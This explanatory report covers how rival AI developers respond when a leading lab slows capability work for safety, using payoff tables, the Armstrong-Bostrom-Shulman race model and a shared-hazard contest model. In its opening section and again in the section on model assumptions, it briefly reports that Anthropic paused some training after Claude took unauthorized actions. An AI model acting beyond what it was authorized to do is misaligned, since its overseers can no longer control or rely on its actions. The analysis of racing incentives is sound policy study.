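# How rival AI developers respond when a frontier leader slows capability work for safety

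## What it means for a leading AI developer to slow down, and the choices its rivals face

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. The leader is the company with the most capable system at a given time, and its followers, or rivals, are the companies that could catch up. People measure the lead, or the gap between leader and follower, in test scores or in the months a follower would need to reach the leader's current level.

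A slowdown is any choice by a developer to advance capability more slowly than it could, for the sake of safety. Theorists have asked for about ten years how rivals would respond if a leader slowed down. The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training and releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

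A developer divides its computing power, staff and AI research agents between capability work and safety work. The agents are copies of its own models that write code and run experiments with little supervision. Capability work means training stronger models. Safety work means getting models to behave as intended (alignment), monitoring them, blocking misuse, and guarding the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Both kinds of work draw on the same resources, so a chip running a safety test is not available to train the next model.

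Outsiders rarely learn how a company divides its resources between capability and safety work, and promises about it are hard to enforce. OpenAI once committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning much more capable AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI broke this commitment.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) when all three were at OpenAI, makes the commercial argument that such a diversion can lose a company its lead. Testing, research on social effects and limits on the product take money and time that could have gone into a faster, less constrained system. The disadvantage is greatest when being first is very profitable, because the first company can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and take up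 scarce hardware, data and talent. Research agents probably increase the disadvantage, because a stronger model also helps to build its successor.

The argument has weaknesses, most of which Askell and colleagues concede. Late entrants can copy the front-runner's research, and in many markets they have done better than the pioneer. The argument also assumes only that safety work adds less to speed than other uses of the same money, not that it adds nothing. And the race may have no definite end, in which case losing a month would set a developer back for a while but not defeat it.

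### Forms of slowdown, and what a rival can see

The measures that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 cover most of the forms a slowdown can take. The mildest is to move people or computing power to safety work while the rest of the company carries on. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rivals learn of such a move if the company announces it or employees talk. A shift of computing power is even harder to detect, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are working on.

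A developer can also finish a model and then wait before using it for research. Anthropic set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities work, and Amodei wants legislation to require at least 60 days. Rivals could not detect either wait without help from inside the company.

Anthropic also put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. It kept smaller experiments going, which Amodei expected to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". Rivals can't see when a training run starts or when it would otherwise have started. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that such a public falsehood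 would bring out a whistleblower. That risk is a reason to believe the announcement, though a weaker one than an inspection would be.

A withheld release is easier to notice because customers and competitors are waiting for the product, but they can't see why the company is withholding it. The model may be dangerous or disappointing, or the company may lack the chips to serve it.

A full pause, in which a developer stops training more capable models, would look like an ordinary interval between releases for the first few months, and eventually like an unusually long one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues instead for pacing, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can keep up with.

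Pacing has no fixed length. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in remarks quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that it means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety bars. Anthropic's delay, for example, may run past January if the company is dissatisfied with its progress. So even a rival that believes the announcement doesn't know how long the delay will last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions.

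### What a rival can do

A rival that learns of a slowdown can speed up, carry on, slow down as well, or wait until it knows more about the size of the lead.

By default, rivals carry on as usual, and this alone lets them gain on a leader that slows down. If the leader is four months ahead and works at half speed for two months, a follower that keeps its usual pace gains a month. Speeding up gains more, but a company already working at full capacity has few ways to do it, and one of them is to take people and chips off its own safety work. Askell and colleagues describe how each cut in safety by one company worsens the expected position of the others and gives them a reason to cut too.

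In this report, matching means slowing down because another developer has slowed. It could happen spontaneously or by design. Under *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from the research centre GovAI, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would also pause related work until everyone had adequate precautions in place.

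A follower may wait for more information before deciding how to respond, which can look like carrying on as before. It might delay an expensive training run, or hold off on cutting its own testing, until the leader's next release shows whether the gap is two months or ten. If the gap is ten months, rushing to catch up would probably be wasted effort.

### Two payoff tables

A rival's best choice among these depends on how it values the outcomes. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, a best response is the choice that serves a developer best, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each developer, that are all best responses to one another, so no developer gains by changing course alone.

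The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote them for any two competitors, mostly with countries in mind. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Follower slows | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the leader slows, the follower gets 3 for slowing and 4 for racing. If the leader races, the follower gets 0 for slowing and 2 for racing. Racing is the follower's best response either way, and since the leader faces the same numbers, the only equilibrium is that both race. Each then gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

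| Assurance game | Follower slows | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a follower whose leader has slowed gets 5 for slowing and 3 for racing, so it slows. If the leader races, the follower gets 1 for racing and 0 for slowing, so it still races. This game, also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, has two equilibria, one in which both slow and one in which both race. The leader's slowdown gives the follower a reason to race in the first table and a reason to slow in the second.

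That holds if the follower can see the slowdown. If it can't, it has to judge how likely the slowdown is to be real. Askell and colleagues say a developer should cooperate when its expected payoff from cooperating exceeds its expected payoff from defecting, given the probability *p* that the other side cooperates. With the assurance payoffs, slowing is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the follower should slow only if *p* is above one third. A follower that gives an announced slowdown a 25% chance of being real should race, even though it would much prefer that both slow. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no probability is high enough to justify slowing.

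The same rule gives the conditions that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation. Trust raises *p*. The other conditions change the payoffs, so that a company gains more from mutual restraint, loses less if it alone shows restraint, gains less from exploiting a rival's restraint, and fares worse if everybody races. Askell and colleagues add that close competition makes cooperation harder, and that repeated dealings usually help because companies can build trust early and punish betrayal later.

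### Who thinks the race resembles which game

Few people in this debate write down a payoff table, so matching them to one takes some interpretation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the prisoner's dilemma to those who think a country, usually the United States, should reach artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans at all cognitive work) before its competitors. They include in this group the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and a US congressional commission that in 2024 proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

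Roussel and colleagues name Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, as proponents of the assurance game view. These writers hold that a race raises the risks of war and of losing control of AI so much that mutual restraint is the only sound course. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the second table by changing the first in steps. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of catastrophic risk, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get lasting dominance over a competitor close behind. A follower facing a slowed leader then gets 3 whether it races or slows. The last change raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation and perhaps deterrence would reduce the risks. Only this change makes slowing the follower's better response, so it deserves scrutiny first.

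Amodei's position partly fits each table. He believes that good safety practice spreads from company to company through recruits and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that suits the second table better. But he also rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which sounds more like the first. A developer's public call for everyone to slow down together doesn't show which game it thinks it is in, because both tables rank mutual slowing above mutual racing. Even a player in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a rule that bound everyone. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had slowed and it were free to race.

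Both tables also treat the leader and the follower as equals, which they aren't. Roussel and colleagues model two states of unequal capability, each of which either pauses or races at a 15% risk of catastrophe. For some values, the frontrunner does best to pause while the laggard, seeing a small chance to overtake, does best to race. They call this region "Subversion", and it is the leader's worst case because pausing is rational for the leader even though the laggard keeps racing. When the two are nearly equal in capability and assign a small enough loss to catastrophe, both race.

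### How far apart the developers are

How much a leading developer loses by slowing down depends on the size of its lead, and estimates of that lead vary with the method. In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The first half of that fits the independent data. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many standard tests into one scale. After reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models gained 14 points per year on it. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. The largest gap equals about three and a half months of progress at that rate, and the error ranges overlap, so even the order is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a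 record of 174, in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed like a US model released about eight months earlier. CAISI estimated each model's ability from 16 tests, much as examiners rank students who have answered different questions. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, so its figure deserves more weight.

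Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. In one popular ranking, it beat the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead might have collapsed. British and American government testers then found, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that it was significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. By November, Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, put the US lead at six to nine months.

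Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%. These figures don't contradict the ones in months, because a small difference in scores can take a short or a long time to close, depending on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI equates an average gap of eight points between closed models and open-weight ones (those anyone can download) with four months in 2026. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the same gap would have equaled nearly seven months.

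All of these measurements use models that outsiders can test, so they miss whatever a leader has built but not yet shown. By these measurements, six weeks is about 40% of a lead of three and a half months and less than a fifth of a lead of eight. In the short run, a leader that slows therefore has more to fear from American rivals than from Chinese ones. A six-week delay might also shorten the lead over Chinese developers by less than six weeks. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that Chinese developers get part of their capability from American models, including by training on those models' outputs, so they have less to learn from when the leader slows.

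## The first race model: enmity, the size of the lead and the number of teams

A leading developer can give up some of its lead to take precautions and still finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of how much it can give up before a rival overtakes it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published the paper as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. Many later models of AI races build on it.

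### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first and wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

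The score is capability minus safety, so both are in the same units, and a lead can be expressed as a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety would delay a developer by ten months, a lead of 0.2 equals two months. In this model, a developer slows down by choosing a higher safety level, *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's safe victory is. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a firm regards another firm's victory as 40% as bad as disaster. On average, then, the winner gets its *s*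 and every loser gets (1 − *e*) times that amount.

Enmity depends on how much a team fears disaster as well as on its hostility to its rivals, so a developer can detest its rival and still have a low *e*. Roussel and colleagues say their model departs from this one by allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. They give a safe win a payoff of 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. If those payoffs are rescaled so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, the enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). Even if losing means losing everything (*W* = 1), a state that thinks a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good has an enmity of only 0.2. The older model therefore already covers their case as one of low enmity.

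### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose that there are two developers, that both know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower has to make up the whole lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be a little below *s* − Δ. If it does this it wins, and gets just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

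*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, and still win. Above that level, the follower prefers to overtake. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

This agrees with the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give and Bova and colleagues restate. An equilibrium, though, also requires that the leader have no reason to add precautions, which depends on what the follower does. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the follower's safety as (1 − *e*) times the leader's. The two scores are then exactly equal, and the leader wins the tie. Any more care would make the leader lose. The follower could win by taking less care, but its payoff would be no better than the one it already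 gets from losing.

The game also has other equilibria. If the follower takes no precautions, it forces the leader down to a safety of Δ, and since the follower loses anyway, it has no reason to change. But the follower would rather lose than win without precautions, so its threat to win that way isn't very believable. Emery-Xu and colleagues add some luck to the race and find a single equilibrium, which approaches the original rule as the amount of luck shrinks to zero.

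In this calculation, the leader's caution is limited by the follower's enmity, meaning how much the follower minds the leader winning. The leader's own enmity only determines how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so the second-placed team always limits the leader. If enmities differ, a more hostile rival further back can matter more. For example, a leader can be completely safe with a lead of 0.3 over a rival whose enmity is 0.3, but can reach a safety level of only 0.6 with a lead of 0.6 over a rival whose enmity is 1. An American leader might be in this position if its Chinese rivals are further behind but mind its victory much more than closer rivals do.

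### A leader that takes more care than its lead allows

The numbers in this part are calculated from the model's rules, not reported by Armstrong and colleagues. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's equilibrium safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Suppose the leader instead commits to a safety level of 0.8 and the follower sees this before choosing. The follower would get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by letting the leader win, but almost 0.6 by overtaking with a safety level just under 0.6, so it overtakes. The leader's payoff falls from 0.4 in equilibrium to about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but the chance of disaster also falls, from 60% to about 40%.

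The leader's caution makes disaster less likely because it lets the follower be more cautious too. The follower needs only to finish just ahead of a slow leader, and because it wants a working AI, it spends the rest of its capability on safety.

The outcome depends considerably on enmity. In each row below, the lead is 0.2 and the leader insists on a safety level of 0.8.

| Enmity | Leader's equilibrium safety | Does the follower overtake? | Leader's payoff: equilibrium, then insisting | Chance of disaster: equilibrium, then insisting |
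|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | No | 1, then 0.8 | 0%, then 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.4, then 0.3 | 60%, then 40% |
| 1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2, then 0 | 80%, then 40% |

At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken, so a safety level of 0.8 is less careful than it could be. At that level, the follower stays behind because doing so gives it a payoff of 0.64, compared with almost 0.6 for overtaking. At an enmity of 1, the leader loses everything by insisting on 0.8, although this halves the danger.

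A small amount of extra caution can make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5, if the leader insists on a safety level of 0.5 rather than 0.8, the follower still overtakes, now with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Insisting makes the race safer only if the leader's safety level is above Δ + Δ/*e*, which is 0.6 here.

At the other extreme, a leader that insists on complete safety loses to a follower whose safety level is just under 0.8. The leader's payoff is then almost 0.4, about what it would get by winning in equilibrium. With half the lead, it does better by losing. Its safety level and payoff in equilibrium would both be only 0.2, whereas choosing complete safety and losing would give it about 0.45. So a leader with a thin lead may have a selfish reason to slow right down if it doesn't much mind its rival winning.

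All of this requires the leader to stick to its choice and the follower to know how large the lead is. The original game gives the leader no way to commit. If it saw the follower at 0.59, it would drop to 0.78 and win. The follower would then drop to 0.57, and so on until the leader reached 0.4 and the follower 0.2, where the follower gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of step-by-step undercutting as one way developers might reach the equilibrium in practice. If the follower thought the lead might be 0.4 rather than 0.2, it would have to drop to 0.4 to be sure of winning. The chance of disaster would then be 60% again, and the leader would be worse off.

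Reducing the enmity between teams would help, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Bova and colleagues study the windfall clause, under which firms promise to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. The clause lowers the effective enmity because it shrinks the prize for winning and because the losers would rather see the winner donate profits than keep them.

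In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose both firms pledge half the prize to causes they regard as only 20% as bad as disaster. The effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Even after the donation, the leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.47. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. They concede that its main weakness is that a firm powerful enough to win such a prize may be powerful enough to break the promise.

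### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

To compare whole races instead of taking the lead as given, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little, but when µ is small, a team can make up almost any shortfall by being reckless. In every version of the model, the danger falls as µ rises and as enmity falls.

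The paper compares three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows every team's capability. With *n* teams and *K* = *en* − *e* + 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

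| Teams know | Chance of disaster | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*) | µ below *en*; zero above |
| Only their own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) | µ below *K* |
| Only their own | *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) | µ at or above *K* |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | µ below *e* |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) | µ at or above *e* |

The first line is the easiest to derive. Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it. The reduction also lowers its expected payoff by ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

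A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of *c*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, so the less capable teams take the risks. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the rule for the leader's safety applies to each race. The last two lines average the result over all possible leads.

Here is what the formulas give at an enmity of 0.5.

| µ | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
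|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, can tell that cutting corners would improve its chances of winning, so it cuts them.

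Whether private or public knowledge of capability is more dangerous depends on µ and enmity. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but then it wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close, which is much more common than a field of weak teams. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous at high µ, but it can be safer at low µ and moderate enmity, as the rows for µ = 1 show. The abstract says only that information increases the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that public knowledge is worse only when small leads decide the race.

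### When extra teams add to the danger

If every team's capability is public, adding teams shortens the expected gap between first and second, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. If no team knows any capability, including its own, an extra team lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks. More teams mean more danger in both cases, except where µ is so high that teams without this information are completely safe.

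The exception is the race in which each team knows only its own capability. Here extra teams raise the risk at low µ but reduce it at high µ, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two, and only weak teams take risks. At µ = 5 the risk falls from 3% to 1%. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging mergers rather than splitting teams up, because the separated groups would remember each other's capabilities and so would no longer know only their own.

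Frontier developers in 2026 publish test results and can try each other's products, so the public-knowledge condition fits them best, though imperfectly. Under that condition, extra competitors are bad for a leader that wants to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

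### What the model assumes

All teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, therefore class the model as a static game, whereas firms in their own model can change speed at any time. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 discussion of the race-model paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically, and may rise a lot if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. For this reason, the commenter doubted that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own capability, but did not extend the objection to the separate finding about rivals' capabilities.

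The objection seems right. A weak team in the model learns only that it must gamble to win, whereas a real developer that tests its own system also learns something about how dangerous it is. Anthropic's pause in some of its training in 2026, after Claude took unauthorized actions, is the sort of reaction the commenter had in mind. The objection weakens the rule for the leader's safety less, because that rule depends on the lead and the enmity when the leader chooses, and a developer could apply it again whenever either changes.

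The model also assumes that there is one finishing line and that one team is certain to win. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the best AI at each stage is already worth a lot, so companies compete to be ahead throughout. The reply agreed that this applies if development passes through many intermediate systems, but defended the simple race model for a superintelligence designed from scratch. Development since then has looked much more like the path through intermediate systems. A third commenter argued that with a thousand teams, several would finish at about the same time and no single one would win.

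Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the finishing line but add luck, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. They call their measure of how much a small lead matters "decisiveness". As it falls towards zero, nobody is willing to take risks, because recklessness hardly improves anyone's chances. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 it was clearer how to build a bomb, and the United States pressed ahead despite fears that a test might ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would by itself explain much of the hurry.

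One commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that the model isn't specific to AI, since bioengineering or a superweapon would fit the same payoffs. A defender of the model replied that with AI either the winner takes everything or everyone loses, whereas coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad. The objector asked whether that would still hold if Hitler had come first. The defender then admitted that the model fits many problems, but still suspected that AI fits it more naturally than most. Predictions about rivals depend less on which technology is in the race than on the level of enmity, meaning how bad it is to come second.

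The assumption that matters most for a slowdown is probably that any increase in safety reduces speed. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, questioned it in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that customers may reward careful companies, and that AI that has to work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. A reader replied that this makes no practical difference, because effort should go to the cases in which incentives discourage safety. That may be good advice about where to work, but it doesn't explain what rivals will do.

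This can change the prediction considerably. Suppose the first half of all precautions doesn't slow a team down. Then no team gains by dropping below a safety level of 0.5, and with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.7, compared with 0.4 under the original rule. Nobody has measured how much safety work can be done without losing speed. That share may also shrink as systems become more capable, if the precautions that matter most by then are ones customers don't notice.

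Finally, the model assumes that only the winner can cause the disaster. Roussel and colleagues list a similar assumption among the limits of their model, because a state that has lost the race might still build a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's precautions and the loser's. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions but bears all of the lost speed, so it takes fewer of them, as with any public good. With enmity at 0.5, equal weight on the two sides' precautions and no knowledge of either side's capability, their formula makes each side's safety a quarter lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless safety was already complete in that case.

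## Contests with a shared risk of catastrophe: whether rivals slow when one lab does

If a catastrophe at any lab would ruin every lab, a lab that slows down makes its rivals safer and improves their chances of beating it. Each of these effects could change how fast the rivals want to go. The economist Li Gan worked out the combined effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026).

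Gan models several labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks a share of its computing power for capability research and keeps it fixed throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Labs that devote a larger share to capability research finish sooner, but with diminishing returns. A lab that halves its share from 50% to 25% finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

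One lab wins a commercial prize, Π. Finishing a month ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 1.08, and finishing a year ahead multiplies them by 2.5. Each lab also has a business worth *B*, which it keeps whether it wins or loses, unless someone causes a catastrophe.

The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Delaying by a month gives safety researchers time to learn things that make all later systems less dangerous, but it also means another month of exposure to existing systems. When labs put 50% of their computing power into research, the learning cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.108 and the exposure adds about 0.026, for a net reduction of a little over 0.08. If safety researchers learned nothing,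 delay would only add exposure, and no lab in the model would want to slow down.

### The price of a month's delay

Suppose three labs are level, each with a one-in-three chance of the prize, and one considers finishing a month later. At the discount rate Gan assumes, the longer wait would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning would also fall by a twentieth, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. In the main scenario the prize is worth 3*B*, so a one-in-three chance of it makes up half of the lab's expected payoff, and losing a twentieth of that half lowers the total by 2.5%. Together, the two effects reduce the lab's expected payoff by 2.75%.

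In return, the lab gets a third of the safety benefit that the industry would get if all three labs waited a month, because it can make only its own systems safer. If *V* is the benefit from everyone waiting, the lab accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%, or 8.3% as Gan rounds it. For any number of labs, *N*, the condition is

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, which is the same as *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

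Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds (0.075 per month in this case), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain, Π/(Π + *NB*).

A common rule limits every lab's speed equally. If it delays all three labs by a month, no lab's odds change, so the 2.5% loss disappears, and all of *V* counts as a benefit. The only remaining loss comes from the discount rate, so the month is worth taking whenever *V* is at least 0.25%, while a racing lab needs *V* to be 33 times as high.

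With these hurdles, three racing labs each put 50% of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. The best common rule for the labs cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, which extends the period to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6%. A rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months cuts research only to 7.7% and lowers the probability only to 47%.

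Most of these numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then sets κ to whatever value makes three racing labs choose 50%. The 8.3% is therefore how much labs would have to value speed to race that fast in a world that dangerous, and isn't evidence of how much real labs value it.

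The gap between the hurdles depends heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle is 1.7%, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. If it is below about 12%, racing at 50% can be explained without a contest, because impatience and neglect of other labs' losses would lead labs to exceed that share even with no prize for being early.

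### Whether rivals follow

When one lab slows a little, the others become more likely to win the prize, which gives them a reason to speed up and a reason to slow down.

Rivals have a reason to speed up when the leader slows, because each month they gain then raises their chance of winning by more. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning, *p*, by κ*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A lab that is almost sure to lose or almost sure to win therefore gains little from a month. A lab whose chance has just risen from 33% to 40% is closer to one half, so each month gained raises its chance slightly more than before.

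Rivals have a reason to slow down because they now have more to lose. A rival's expected payoff if everyone survives is *B* + Π*p*, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. When the prize Π is large compared with *B*, a better chance *p* of winning raises this payoff considerably, and the rival becomes more careful. When the prize is small, the payoff hardly changes and the rival speeds up.

Putting the two together, the gain from a month of speed, as a fraction of what the lab has at stake, is κΠ*p*(1 − *p*)/(*B* + Π*p*). In an appendix, Gan shows that for labs in nearly equal positions this gain falls as a rival's odds improve if

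Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2).

Rivals then slow when one lab slows. If the ratio is smaller than *N*(*N* − 2), they speed up.

With two labs, the rival always slows at least a little, however small the prize, because *p*(1 − *p*) is already at its peak at even odds and only the reason to be careful remains. With three labs, a rival slows only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps. That multiple rises to eight with four labs and 15 with five. Rivals therefore slow less readily in a crowded field, where each lab starts with poor odds and has a lot to gain from improving them.

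Gan's main scenario has three labs and a ratio of exactly three, so a small slowdown by one lab leaves its rivals' speed unchanged. A large slowdown makes the rivals slow down too, because it raises their odds of winning well above one third, and beyond that point the gain from speed declines.

These labs start level, so none of them is a leader in the usual sense. Gan doesn't apply the formula to unequal labs, but it can be tried on them because whether a rival speeds up depends on its own odds of winning. When the prize is worth 3*B*, the turning point is a one-third chance of winning. A lab a year ahead of two level followers has a 55% chance, which leaves each follower with about 22%. If that leader slowed slightly, both followers would want to go faster, since their odds are below the turning point. If the prize were worth ten times *B*, the turning point would be about 23%, and the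 followers would barely react. So a follower close behind is more likely to slow than one far behind, nearly the opposite of the intuition that a close rival is the one to fear.

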